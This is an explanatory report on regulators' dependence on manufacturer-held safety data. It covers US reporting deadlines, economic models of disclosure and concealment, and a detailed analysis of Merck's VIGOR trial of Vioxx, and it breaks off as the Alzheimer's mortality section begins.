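# Regulators' dependence on manufacturer-held safety data, and cases of withheld evidence

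## How safety evidence about products on sale reaches a regulator

Manufacturer-held data is safety evidence that only the firm has unless it shares it, such as complaint files, returned units, raw trial data, test results and logs. Regulators of medicines, medical devices, vehicles and household goods depend on it for post-market surveillance, the collection and review of safety evidence after a product goes on sale. Testing before sale covers a limited number of patients or prototypes, so rare faults and harms that develop slowly tend to appear only once the product is in use, when complaints go to the manufacturer. Legislators have responded with reporting duties, which require firms to tell a regulator about a defect, injury or incident within a set time.

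Manufacturers have a mixed record of reporting safety evidence to regulators. Merck was accused of withholding evidence about its painkiller Vioxx, as were Guidant over its implantable defibrillators, Takata over its airbags, Boeing over its flight-control software MCAS and Cruise over its driverless cars. Withholding here means giving safety evidence late, in part, in false form or not at all. Several of these cases ended in guilty pleas or admissions, while Merck has contested the accusation. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, now hold similar private records about what their systems do, and the first laws requiring them to report incidents are recent.

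### From a failed pump to a report

Suppose an infusion pump, the bedside device that meters a drug into a vein, stops in an American hospital and the patient deteriorates. At first, the nurse on duty has all the evidence. If she attributes the deterioration to the illness, or replaces the pump without writing anything down, the evidence reaches neither the manufacturer nor the regulator, even though no firm has concealed anything.

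Suppose she does report it. The hospital now holds the pump and the patient's record, and it has 10 work days to report. The federal rule, as reproduced by FindLaw, requires it to report a device-related death to both the manufacturer and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of drugs and devices. It must report a serious injury only to the manufacturer, or to FDA if it does not know who the manufacturer is. The hospital must also send FDA an annual report. Until that arrives, FDA may have only the manufacturer's account of a serious injury.

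The pump goes back to its maker, which then holds the physical evidence. Engineers there can open the case, read the memory and compare the motor with others from the same batch. Once they have taken the pump apart, nobody outside the firm can repeat the examination. The Code of Federal Regulations' *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?*, in the text of June 2026, requires the firm to investigate each event and evaluate its cause. The firm must report what it could learn by testing the device as well as what its files already contain, but it can keep the pump.

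Someone at the firm then decides whether the event is reportable. A death or serious injury is reportable if the information "reasonably suggests" that the device may have caused or contributed to it. A malfunction that hurt nobody is reportable if a repeat would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury. Both tests depend on the firm's judgement. Events that the firm decides are not reportable stay in its complaint file, and FDA will learn of them only through an inspection. Otherwise, the firm sends FDA an adverse event report, which is a report that a person was harmed while using a product, whether or not the product caused the harm. For a near miss, it sends a malfunction report instead. Either report can omit much of what the firm knows, such as a test result that pointed to another cause, a disagreement among the engineers, or a dozen similar complaints filed under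 a different heading.

### Duties and deadlines in the United States

The deadlines may be less strict than they look, because the event that starts them matters at least as much as the number of days allowed. That event differs considerably between sectors.

Device makers have 30 calendar days to submit a report after becoming aware of a reportable event. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (*21 CFR Part 803*), a manufacturer is aware as soon as any of its employees is. The deadline shortens to 5 work days when the event requires remedial action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health, under the section titled *If I am a manufacturer, in which circumstances must I submit a 5-day report?*

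The main deadline for reporting adverse drug events is 15 calendar days. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences*, in the text of July 2026, applies it to events that are both serious and unexpected. Serious events include death, immediate danger to life, hospitalisation, lasting disability, birth defects and some other important medical events. An event is unexpected if the drug's current label does not list it. Other events go into periodic reports, quarterly for three years after approval and yearly after that. So once a harm is on the label, further deaths from it go into the periodic reports, even if they happen far more often than anyone foresaw.

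When an adverse event occurs in a study that a firm runs after approval, the firm must file a 15-day report only if it concludes that there is a reasonable possibility that the drug caused the event. The periodic reports otherwise leave study events out. A heart attack in a company trial that the company attributes to chance therefore need not reach FDA by either route, although other duties or the trial's eventual results may bring it to light. The firm must still keep records of all adverse events known to it, including raw data, for 10 years. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Other postmarketing reports* also requires firms to report certain problems with drugs already in distribution, such as contamination, within 3 working days.

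Carmakers have 5 working days to report a safety defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* (2020), the count begins only when the firm or NHTSA has determined that the defect is related to safety, and the reporting section sets no limit on how long the firm may take to decide. The report, due only after that determination, must include the number of vehicles that may have the defect and a chronology of the warranty claims, field reports and other information behind the decision, with dates of receipt. The nuclear industry has a tighter rule. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Notification of failure to comply or existence of a defect* generally gives a firm 60 days from discovery to finish its evaluation.

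The Consumer Product Safety Commission regulates most other consumer goods. Section 15(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act requires manufacturers, importers, distributors and retailers to inform the commission immediately of a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or of an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. The commission's regulations define "immediately" as within 24 hours of obtaining information that reasonably supports the conclusion that such a defect or risk exists. A firm that is unsure may investigate first, normally for no more than 10 working days.

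### The early-warning data on vehicles

A carmaker's determination can come late. In the TREAD Act of 2000, Congress added a second channel that does not depend on it, requiring NHTSA to collect early-warning data. Manufacturers of 5,000 or more light vehicles a year now file this data every quarter. According to FindLaw's January 2025 copy of the rule, each filing covers the current model year and the previous nine. It contains the number of vehicles produced, an entry for each death or injury attributed in a claim or notice to a possible defect, and copies of certain field reports, which are assessments of failures by the manufacturer's staff or representatives. For customer complaints, warranty claims, property damage claims and field reports in general, the manufacturer sends only counts, sorted by vehicle system.

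Counts by vehicle system are imprecise. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015), an audit that followed General Motors' recall of millions of cars with faulty ignition switches, found 24 broad codes for vehicles that may each have more than 15,000 components. A fault in an airbag part inside a seat could fall under airbags, seats or the electrical system. NHTSA staff also told the auditors that some manufacturers avoided the word "fire" in field reports and wrote phrases such as "strange odor" instead. NHTSA cannot trace a count to a particular car or incident without asking for more documents.

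NHTSA has reached much the same view. Its *Proposed Improvements to Early Warning Reporting Data* (2023), a study that Congress had ordered, ranked counts of complaints and field reports among the least effective parts of the system and copies of individual documents among the most effective. The study also identified a larger gap in the early-warning rule, which does not require manufacturers to report safety issues they are still evaluating internally. NHTSA proposed that manufacturers list these issues every two months. Even with its proposed changes, the agency expected to draw on less than 10 per cent of the data available to manufacturers when analysing incidents without a claim of death, injury or damage.

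That percentage is based on a count of records in 2021. The missing nine-tenths are warranty claims and customers' complaints to the firm, many of them presumably about minor problems such as rattles and paint, so the share of real safety evidence that NHTSA misses could be much smaller. However, the agency expects the earliest or strongest signals of a new defect to appear in these records.

NHTSA can follow up on deaths and injuries by asking the manufacturer in writing for the claim, the police report and the data from the car's event recorder, which stores what the vehicle did before and during a crash. In 2021 the agency asked about every fatal incident and 18 per cent of non-fatal ones.

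### Why a count is not a rate

Return to the pump, and suppose that FDA has received 20 reports of it stopping without warning over one year. Whether that is alarming depends on two numbers that the reports do not contain. One is the denominator, the number of units or people exposed. The other is the share of failures that anyone reported. If each failure produces at most one report, then:

failure rate = reports ÷ (share of failures reported × units in use)

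The table applies this to the same 20 reports and gives failures per 100,000 pumps.

| Pumps in use | Half of failures reported | One in ten reported | One in a hundred reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 400 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 4 | 20 | 200 |

The share of pumps that failed within the year could be anywhere from 4 in 100,000 to 1 in 5, a 5,000-fold range. The firm knows roughly how many pumps it has shipped. It does not know what share of failures is reported, but it can estimate that share better than the FDA can because it also sees service returns that never led to reports.

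Trends in the number of reports are also hard to interpret. Reports can double because the product is getting worse, because sales have doubled, or because a newspaper ran a story about it. Some reports describe harm the product did not contribute to, and under FDA's drug rule a firm that files a report may deny that its drug caused the event.

Regulators also sometimes lack a denominator detailed enough to be useful. The individual drug report records the patient's age, the dose and the lot number, but not how many other people took the drug. Vehicle filings do include production figures, but the rule lets firms identify vehicles only by make, model and model year, and NHTSA complained that this breaks the link between incidents and production. A fault confined to one engine or one assembly plant is lost in the average for the model. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General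 also found that NHTSA's analysts had never worked out what their statistical tests would show if there were no defects, so they could not separate a real trend from chance.

### Why regulators rely on firms at all

Regulators depend on manufacturers for safety data partly because their budgets are limited. At the time of a 2015 audit, the defects office of the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had 13 people to collect and analyse data, 20 to investigate and 8 to manage recalls. It received about 330 consumer complaints a day and set aside about 90 per cent of them at the initial screening. An agency of this size could not run its own complaint desk and failure laboratory for every carmaker.

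Expertise is scarcer still. In June 2007 General Motors gave NHTSA a state trooper's report on a fatal crash that identified the ignition switch as a possible reason why the airbags had not deployed. Two members of staff reviewed it, and neither noted the link. Officials told the auditors that they had been uncertain at the time about the conditions under which the airbags were supposed to deploy. The episode is a useful corrective, since here the evidence did arrive and the regulator missed it. (The audit did not assess whether General Motors had disclosed everything it knew.)

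Regulators also depend on manufacturers for access to returned parts, design files and software, which are kept on the firms' premises. NHTSA has the legal power to inspect manufacturers' records for compliance with early-warning reporting, but in 2015 its officials said that they had never used it, and the head of the defects office said that it relied on the "honor system". Its requests for the documents behind the reported counts had fallen from an average of 23 a year in 2006–2009 to 4 a year in 2010–2014, which staff attributed to their workload. One carmaker left out about 1,700 death and injury claims. NHTSA employees had telephoned it about inconsistencies in late 2011 or early 2012, but the agency took no enforcement action until the firm disclosed the omission in October 2014. A maker of recreational vehicles failed to file required data for more than ten years, which it blamed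 on internal miscommunication and a software failure. Regulators can fine firms for such lapses only after learning of them. Congress has also barred NHTSA from imposing undue burdens on manufacturers, and requires it to weigh their costs against its own ability to use the data.

Confidentiality law mostly restricts what regulators can do with evidence once they have it. The Freedom of Information Act exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information from release, and the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose such material without legal authority. NHTSA treats all early-warning data on warranty claims, field reports and consumer complaints as confidential. The Consumer Product Safety Commission must generally give a manufacturer notice and a chance to comment before it publishes information that identifies the firm. These restrictions have some justification,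 because warranty data would show competitors where a product is weak and what it costs to repair, and firms that fear publication may record less or hand less over. But the restrictions also prevent doctors, academics and rival engineers from checking the material, and they might notice what an overstretched agency has missed.

None of these laws entitles a firm to keep a reportable event from the regulator. But the early-warning rule exempts field reports covered by attorney-client privilege or the protection for lawyers' working papers, so the regulator may never see an analysis that a firm carries out under its lawyers' direction.

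Four kinds of failure follow from this arrangement. A firm can analyse its own data selectively, leaving out the events that count against it. It can give late notice by delaying a decision that is largely its own. It can falsify results, because the regulator usually sees the firm's account of a test rather than the test itself. Finally, a regulator is in practice several offices, and a firm may disclose evidence to only some of them, so the people who have to act on it may not receive it.

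## Why a firm may keep bad evidence to itself or never collect it

A well-known argument in economics is that a firm should gain nothing by withholding evidence. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, illustrated it with a monopolist who sells apples in closed boxes. Each box holds between 0 and 100 apples. The seller knows the number and may keep quiet or be vague about it, but may not lie. If he says that a box contains at least six apples, a sensible buyer concludes that it contains exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said seven. If he says nothing, the buyer concludes that the box is empty.

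The same reasoning applies to risk. Suppose a product is equally likely to have any of five risk levels, with an expected harm to the buyer of $10, $20, $30, $40 or $50. Buyers would pay $100 for a harmless version, and they deduct whatever harm they expect. Each firm knows its own level and can prove it at no cost. If all the firms stay silent, buyers expect the average harm of $30 and pay $70. A firm at the $10 level could then get $90 by disclosing, and a firm at the $20 level could get $80, so both disclose. Buyers now know that any silent firm is at $30 or worse, so they lower their offer.

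| Risk levels still silent | Average harm | Price of a silent firm's product | Who gains by disclosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 to $50 | $30 | $70 | The $10 and $20 firms |
| $30, $40, $50 | $40 | $60 | The $30 firm |
| $40, $50 | $45 | $55 | The $40 firm |
| $50 | $50 | $50 | Nobody |

Only the most dangerous product is left, and buyers can work out its risk from its maker's silence. Economists call this process unravelling.

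Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who has several pieces of data and can conceal any of them but not misreport them. The buyer responds with "extreme skepticism", so the salesman can do no better than disclose everything. Milgrom meant the model to cover regulated firms and their regulators too.

If real markets worked like this, reporting duties would be largely unnecessary. Grossman concluded that a law requiring disclosure is unjustified where disclosure costs nothing, but he told readers to view this conclusion "with extreme caution". He assumed that buyers can check any claim at no cost after the sale and that they know the seller is informed. Milgrom made the even stronger assumption that a buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", which no buyer of an infusion pump can do.

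Buyers also have to know what to ask. Grossman conceded that a disclosure law may help when they don't, as with a house that has many possible defects. Knowing what to ask about a car is harder still. Milgrom found that when a buyer can take in only a few of the available observations, the salesman reports the most favourable ones. Some buyers never draw the inference. In the model in *Products Liability, Signaling and Disclosure*, even a small fraction of consumers who always assume that a product is safe raises firms' profits and weakens their incentive to disclose.

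Evidence that emerges after a sale fits the argument badly for another reason. The apple seller discloses to get a better price for a box he has yet to sell. A pump maker that discovers a fault may already have sold most of its pumps, and disclosing the fault exposes the firm to recall costs and lawsuits over those pumps.

### When buyers cannot tell whether the firm has evidence

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information that would affect their firm's share price. One answer, which later economists have built on, is that investors do not know whether the managers have any information to disclose. A firm with bad news can therefore stay silent and be mistaken for one with nothing to report. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* extends the point to witnesses, since listeners are often unsure how much a witness knows, and finds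 that unravelling no longer occurs.

The effect is easy to calculate in a simple case. Let product quality be spread evenly between 0, the most dangerous, and 1, the safest. A share q of firms have evidence of their own quality and can prove it, while the rest know nothing. A firm with evidence discloses if its quality is above some threshold t and otherwise stays silent. At the threshold it must be indifferent between the two, so t has to equal the average quality of all silent firms:

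t = [(1 − q)/2 + q·t²/2] ÷ [(1 − q) + q·t]

The bottom line is the share of firms that are silent. It consists of the ignorant firms, 1 − q, and the concealing firms, q·t. The top line weights each group by its average quality, which is 1/2 for the ignorant and t/2 for the concealing. The equation simplifies to t = √(1 − q) ÷ (1 + √(1 − q)), which gives these results:

| Firms with evidence (q) | Threshold (t) | Concealing firms as a share of all firms | Concealing firms as a share of silent firms |
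|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 21% | 29% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 22% | 68% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 9% | 90% |

When half of firms have evidence, those with products in the worst 41 per cent conceal it. Buyers value every silent firm's product at 0.41, which is the correct average for the group. But they overvalue the products of concealing firms, which average only 0.21, and undervalue those of firms that have no evidence, which average 0.5. The concealing firms therefore gain at the expense of the firms with nothing to disclose.

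When nine in ten firms have evidence, buyers judge silence much more harshly and the threshold falls to 0.24. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (2026) also finds, in a more general model, that silence suggests concealment more strongly when a sender is more likely to be informed. Yet the proportion of all firms that conceal evidence hardly changes, rising from 21 to 22 per cent, because more firms now have evidence to conceal. On these numbers, concealment becomes rare only when almost every firm has evidence and buyers know it.

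The calculation assumes that safe and dangerous products are equally likely to generate evidence, as *The Kind of Silence* (2022) states explicitly for firms in financial markets. This is clearly wrong for products already in use, since dangerous ones produce more complaints and returned units. Makers of safe products then have little to report, so silence is normal and a firm withholding bad evidence attracts less suspicion. A product's novelty may also matter. *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing* (2026) finds that firms disclose less when the underlying value is more uncertain, at least if the market interprets disclosures imperfectly.

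A regulator may be no better able than a buyer to tell why a firm has reported nothing. If the agency never inspects the firm's files, a quarter with no reported problems could mean that nothing happened, that nobody looked into the complaints, or that the firm looked into them and withheld what it found.

### Why a duty to disclose can discourage testing

Compulsory disclosure can backfire when firms decide for themselves whether to test, as Polinsky and Shavell (2010) showed in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*. In their model, a firm does not know its product's risk at first and must pay to learn it, and consumers cannot see whether it has done so.

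Suppose, with the same five risk levels, that disclosure is voluntary and half of the firms have tested. Those that find a harm of $10, $20 or $30 disclose it, and those that find $40 or $50 stay silent. Of every ten firms, five are silent because they never tested and two because they are concealing bad results. The average harm across these seven is about $34, so buyers pay about $66 for a silent firm's product. A firm that tests will receive $90, $80 or $70 if it discloses the result and $66 if it conceals it, or about $74 on average. A firm that does not test receives $66, so testing is worth more than $8 a unit.

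Now suppose the law requires firms to disclose whatever they find. A firm that tests receives $90, $80, $70, $60 or $50, an average of $70. A firm that does not test also receives $70, because buyers no longer suspect it of hiding anything. Testing no longer increases what a firm receives on average, so a firm that has to pay for it will not test.

The duty reduces the value of testing in two ways. Firms can no longer hide a bad result, and those that never tested are no longer suspected of hiding one. The effect is less stark in Polinsky and Shavell's full model than in this example, because a firm that knows its risk can also set a more profitable price, so testing keeps some value even under a duty. With a straight-line demand curve, that value is half of what the information is worth to society. Polinsky and Shavell concluded that either rule could be better overall and could not find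 a simple condition for choosing between them.

*Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure* (2022) reaches a broadly similar result. In its worked example, the sender pays for evidence only if the evidence is fairly cheap and the cost of certifying it is small but not too small. If certification were free, the sender would presumably have no excuse for staying silent, and so could not profit from a test that might go badly.

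It is less clear how much of this applies to products already on sale. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, firms use test results to set prices, and customers use them to decide whether to buy. Nobody redesigns or recalls anything, although that is usually the main reason for wanting safety evidence after a sale. A firm may have reason to test because it expects to repair a fault cheaply if it finds it early, but the model omits this incentive. Firms also receive complaints and returned units without seeking them. They can still choose how hard to investigate, and the incentive to stop early is much the same as the incentive not to test.

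The model also assumes that the state can at least sometimes discover whether a firm has information. Without that ability, a duty to disclose is close to voluntary in practice, and the firm will weigh the cost of disclosure against the fine and the chance of getting caught.

Polinsky and Shavell noted that compulsory disclosure would clearly be preferable if the government could also control how much firms test. Existing testing rules are narrow. American bicycle makers must test their brakes for a rider of 150 pounds, but need not test them for a heavier rider or check how long the cables last. Mattress makers must test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes, but not the toxicity of the smoke. Regulators can require only the tests they think of, and the firm is more likely to know which other tests would be revealing. The rule that device makers must investigate each reportable event is broader,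 since it applies to whatever goes wrong, but it still lets the firm decide how thoroughly to investigate.

### When knowledge creates liability

Lawsuits can create the same incentive. Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, examined claims over harms such as cancer that appear long after exposure. American courts required the victim to produce scientific research linking the product to the illness. The manufacturer was best placed to do that research and had the most to lose from it. Victims could rarely prove their case if the manufacturer did no research. A manufacturer that found a risk had produced evidence victims could use against it, and even an exemplary testing programme did not reliably protect it from liability. Wagner reported that no toxicity research was available for more than 80 per cent of chemicals in commerce.

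That figure shows how little testing there was, but not how much of the gap was due to liability. Wagner blamed failures in markets and regulation as well as the courts. She separated questions that science could not answer, for ethical or practical reasons, from those that remained open because nobody had paid for the research. Only the unfunded research can be attributed to a firm's choice. Her argument is also weaker for injuries that appear at once, such as a wound from an exploding airbag, because linking them to the product does not require a study of thousands of people. That link does not, however, prove that the firm knew of the defect.

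Regulation can also discourage firms from looking for evidence of harm. Wagner (2004) argued that existing laws often do not require firms to assess the harm they may cause, and penalise those that do with further regulation. Her *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (2023) describes firms that delay or reduce their liability by controlling the research on which it depends. Reporting deadlines that start only when a firm has recognised a defect create a milder incentive to remain ignorant.

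Strict liability, under which a firm pays for harm however careful it was, seems to solve this problem. Polinsky and Shavell found that it makes voluntary and compulsory disclosure equivalent in their basic model. Consumers expect full compensation, so bad news does not put them off, and the firm wants to know its risk because it will pay for the harm. Grossman proposed a similar solution for qualities that a seller cannot easily prove. The seller would offer a full warranty against breakdown, which a seller of poor goods could not do cheaply. He was surprised that firms did not use warranties more.

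Neither remedy works unless the injured person can show what caused the injury, which the victims Wagner describes could not do. Negligence does not help much either, because in Polinsky and Shavell's model firms meet the standard of care, escape liability and have the same reasons as before to hide or avoid information. Lin's *Deciphering the Chemical Soup* (2010) proposes that courts treat the failure to test a chemical as a public nuisance, even without proof of physical injury. Firms could then be held liable for not testing, but judges would have to decide how much testing is enough.

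### How regulators obtain information from reluctant firms

Unlike a buyer, an agency can demand answers. In 1950 the Supreme Court described this as a power to get information from those best able to give it and "most interested in not doing so". Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson (2004) argued in *Seeking Truth for Power* that using this power is a strategic game. Firms readily share facts that help them, but a regulator also needs the unhelpful ones, and often needs explanations as well as counts. After Firestone tyres blew out, for example, NHTSA had to work out how far the blowouts were due to heat, low pressure, the tyres' design or manufacture, or the vehicles.

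Coglianese and colleagues compared an industry's silence to a collective-action problem, in which each member's private interest can conflict with the group's. In a working-paper version, *Securing Truth for Power*, they wrote that a firm cannot take back what it has disclosed, and that the government can use it to regulate the whole sector. All firms may therefore prefer that nobody talks, but one of them might gain by talking, for instance if it already has a safer design and would welcome a rule that its rivals will struggle to meet. Regulators cannot usually pay for information, but they can build relationships with firms like this one. Coglianese and colleagues were willing to accept a degree of closeness that critics would call regulatory capture if it produced better rules.

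Coglianese and colleagues argued that such dealings work best in private, because other firms are likely to punish a "squealer". They therefore wanted administrative law to leave regulators some privacy. The risk of retaliation strengthens the case for confidentiality, but confidentiality also prevents outsiders from telling whether the regulator received all the relevant information or only the part that suited its informant.

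The argument also applies less well to evidence of a defect in one firm's product. It was mainly about the information agencies need to write rules for an industry, which several firms may have and any of them could reveal. Rivals might be delighted to expose a defect, but they do not have the complaint files or the returned units, so the regulator may have no other firm to ask.

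## Leaving events out of an analysis: Merck and Vioxx

A firm that runs its own clinical trials holds the patient records and has considerable influence over which events reach the published analysis. Merck, an American drug company, was in this position with Vioxx (rofecoxib), a painkiller that went on sale in the United States in May 1999. Merck hoped to show that Vioxx caused fewer ulcers and stomach bleeds than older painkillers. Critics have since accused the company of leaving three heart attacks out of a journal article and of giving the FDA a misleading count of deaths in trials on Alzheimer's disease. The heart attacks are better known, but the deaths are more relevant to this report because the FDA had to rely on Merck's count.

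### The VIGOR trial and its two cut-off dates

The heart attacks occurred in a trial called VIGOR (Vioxx Gastrointestinal Outcomes Research). In *Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen*, Bombardier, Laine and colleagues (2000) reported randomly assigning half of 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis to take 50 mg of rofecoxib a day, twice the maximum dose approved for long-term use, and half to take naproxen, an older painkiller. As Merck had wanted, fewer patients on rofecoxib had a confirmed ulcer, bleed or similar event over a median of nine months (56, against 121 on naproxen).

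Independent committees also reviewed heart attacks and strokes, but only for a later analysis that would pool several trials, and VIGOR's design did not include a separate analysis of them. Thomas Schnitzer, a VIGOR author from outside Merck, said in Pharmaceutical Executive's *Thought Leader* (2006) that the trial's independent safety board decided during the trial that it needed to look at these events, and set a cut-off date for collecting them. That date was 10 February 2000, about a month before the gastrointestinal count ended. (Schnitzer remembered a gap of "two weeks or so", but the extra follow-up in the journal's later tables comes to about five weeks per patient.) Three patients on rofecoxib and none on naproxen had heart attacks after the cut-off.

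Fixing a cut-off in advance prevents a firm from waiting to stop counting until the results look favourable. Using two dates in one article, with a longer period for the drug's benefits than for its harms, is harder to justify. How far in advance the date was fixed also matters. Krumholz, Ross and colleagues (2007), who had all advised lawyers suing Merck, defended their article *What have we learnt from Vioxx?* in a published exchange with one of Merck's lawyers. By their account, the safety board asked for the cardiovascular analysis in late December 1999. If so, the cut-off was presumably chosen only weeks before it took effect, almost a year after the first patients had enrolled.

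### What the three heart attacks changed

The risk ratio compares the rate of heart attacks in the two groups. Each rate is the number of heart attacks divided by the person-years of exposure, where one person-year is one patient taking part for a year:

risk ratio = (heart attacks on rofecoxib ÷ person-years on rofecoxib) ÷ (heart attacks on naproxen ÷ person-years on naproxen)

*Expression of Concern* (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005) gives the figures with and without the missing cases. The lower two rows of the table leave out patients who should have been taking aspirin because of a history of heart disease or stroke.

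| Patients and data | Heart attacks on rofecoxib (person-years) | Heart attacks on naproxen (person-years) | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, without the three | 17 (2,315) | 4 (2,316) | 4.25 | 1.39 to 17.37 |
| All, with the three | 20 (2,698) | 4 (2,699) | 5.00 | 1.68 to 20.13 |
| Aspirin not indicated, without the three | 9 (2,220) | 4 (2,224) | 2.25 | 0.63 to 10.02 |
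| Aspirin not indicated, with the three | 12 (2,593) | 4 (2,597) | 3.00 | 0.91 to 12.78 |

The intervals are very wide because only four people on naproxen had heart attacks, and the intervals with and without the three cases overlap almost entirely. Schnitzer argued that four times the risk and five times the risk are "essentially the same", and the arithmetic largely supports him. The rate on rofecoxib rose only from 0.73 to 0.74 heart attacks per 100 person-years. The ratio rose because nobody on naproxen had a heart attack in the extra weeks, and at that group's earlier rate there was about an even chance that it would have none.

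The omission mattered more for judging who was at risk, because all three patients belonged to the group with no clear need for aspirin. Bombardier and colleagues had written that the difference between the drugs was not significant in that group, which could reassure a doctor whose patient had no history of heart trouble. Curfman and colleagues called the resulting contrast between the two groups of patients misleading. Even with the three cases included, the confidence interval for this group contains 1, so the difference would still not have been significant by the usual test.

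The way the article expressed the heart-attack risk probably obscured more than the omission of three cases did. Berman (2021), in *How Vioxx Exposed Conflicts of Interest at the Food and Drug Administration*, pointed out that the article gave the risk of stomach events on rofecoxib relative to naproxen, but the risk of heart attacks on naproxen relative to rofecoxib. Readers therefore saw a relative risk of 0.2 for naproxen instead of a four- or five-fold risk for Merck's drug. Including the three cases would not have changed the printed figure, since 1 ÷ 4.25 and 1 ÷ 5 both round to 0.2. Berman overstates this in calling it a single statement buried in the text, because the heart-attack result also appears in the abstract.

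### Whether naproxen protected the heart

VIGOR had no placebo group, so its result could mean either that rofecoxib caused heart attacks or that naproxen prevented them. Both explanations have a plausible mechanism. Naproxen blocks COX-1, an enzyme that helps blood platelets clump, and aspirin protects the heart in much the same way. Rofecoxib blocks a related enzyme, COX-2, but not COX-1. COX-2 may help blood vessels make prostacyclin, which opposes clotting. The investigators had recognised before the results that drugs like naproxen might lower the risk of clots, so Merck did not invent the idea afterwards.

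The ratio of 5 is rofecoxib's effect divided by naproxen's, each measured against no treatment. One can therefore calculate how harmful rofecoxib must have been for any given benefit from naproxen.

| Heart attacks prevented by naproxen | Risk on rofecoxib against no treatment, if the ratio is 5.00 | The same, if the ratio is 1.68 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 times | 1.7 times |
| 25% | 3.8 times | 1.3 times |
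| 50% | 2.5 times | 0.8 times |
| 80% | 1.0 times | 0.3 times |

On VIGOR's central estimate, rofecoxib was harmless only if naproxen prevented four in five heart attacks, which would be a remarkable effect. At the lower end of the confidence interval, naproxen would have needed to prevent only about 40 per cent, which VIGOR alone could not rule out. But Shari Targum, an FDA medical officer, noted in February 2001 that no placebo-controlled trial of naproxen supported the theory that it protected the heart. She added, in a passage Berman quotes, that naproxen "would be the preferred drug" for the heart whichever explanation was right.

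Trials against placebo could separate the two explanations, because a placebo does not protect the heart. One such trial, APPROVe, tested whether rofecoxib prevented growths in the colon. Among its 2,586 patients, 46 on rofecoxib had heart attacks, strokes or other clotting events, against 26 on placebo, according to *A review of the benefits and risks of nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs*. This is strong evidence that rofecoxib itself did harm, but it does not rule out some protection from naproxen. The ratio was under 2 in APPROVe and 5 in VIGOR, and naproxen, VIGOR's high dose or chance could each account for part of the gap.

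The ADAPT trial compared naproxen with placebo in people aged 70 and over. Its organisers suspended treatment in December 2004 after bad news about another painkiller it was testing. Nissen (2006) judged in *ADAPT* that stopping early had left data nobody could interpret reliably.

### Who did not have the data

In December 2005 Curfman and colleagues, editors of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, issued an expression of concern about the VIGOR article, which the journal had published. Journals use these notices when they doubt an article but have not retracted it. The editors had learned of the three heart attacks in 2001, when FDA published updated data, and had assumed that the authors heard of them too late to include them. They changed their minds after seeing a Merck memorandum dated 5 July 2000, obtained by subpoena in a lawsuit. It indicated that at least two of the authors had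 known of the cases at least two weeks before submitting their first revision, and four and a half months before publication.

Merck (2005) replied the same day that the article fairly described the results as of a cut-off date chosen in advance, and that the three events were reported after that date. The company had disclosed the events to FDA in 2000, they were presented publicly at an FDA advisory committee in February 2001, and Merck had mentioned them in later press releases. Merck also maintained that they did not materially change the article's conclusions.

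The editors also charged that someone had deleted other cardiovascular data from the manuscript two days before its first submission in May 2000. Curfman told HealthDay that a Merck editor had removed material that included the numbers of heart attacks and deaths, but Schnitzer said that the deleted table was empty. The journal reaffirmed its concern in 2006, and the authors from outside Merck stood by the article.

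On this evidence, Merck did not withhold data on the three heart attacks from FDA. The journal's editors, its reviewers and the doctors who read the article did not receive the data. Those doctors had no public source for the missing cases until February 2001, eleven weeks after publication, when the figures became available in FDA's committee papers. Even then, a doctor who relied on the article would not have known to look there.

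The journal bears some responsibility for the rest of the delay. James Wright, a Canadian critic of the drug whom several law firms had retained in the litigation, told the Canadian Medical Association Journal that the editors should have acted in February 2001. Merck's lawyer observed that the editors acted only after trial lawyers had sought their testimony. Curfman and colleagues answer that until late 2005 they did not know when the authors had learned of the cases.

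Most of the authors may not have had the data either. Schnitzer said that the investigators outside Merck did not learn of the extra events until six months after publication, although by then the figures had been public for some time. He saw little wrong with this, because the events lay outside the planned analysis. Outside authors lend a trial credibility, but they may see only the data the sponsor shows them. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* relates that the published report of another Merck trial of Vioxx omitted some deaths, and that Jeffrey Lisse, its first author, said he had gone with "the cardiovascular data that was presented to me".

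This can still happen. In July 2026 the *New England Journal of Medicine* retracted the paper reporting the main trial behind FDA's approval of avacopan, a drug for inflamed blood vessels. MedPage Today's *NEJM Retracts Pivotal ADVOCATE Trial of FDA-Approved Avacopan* (2026) reported that the two academic authors had asked for the retraction after discovering that nine patients' results had been reassessed without the authors' knowledge, when it was already possible to see who had taken the drug.

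### Deaths in the Alzheimer's trials

While the argument over naproxen continued, Merck was comparing rofecoxib with placebo in older people to see whether it could prevent or slow Alzheimer's disease. *Reporting Mortality Findings in Trials of Rofecoxib for Alzheimer Disease* (Psaty and Kronmal, 2008) uses documents from a New Jersey lawsuit to compare what Merck knew about deaths in these trials with what it told the FDA. Kronmal had been a paid expert for people suing Merck, but he and Psaty wrote the article without payment from the lawyers and relied only on public documents.

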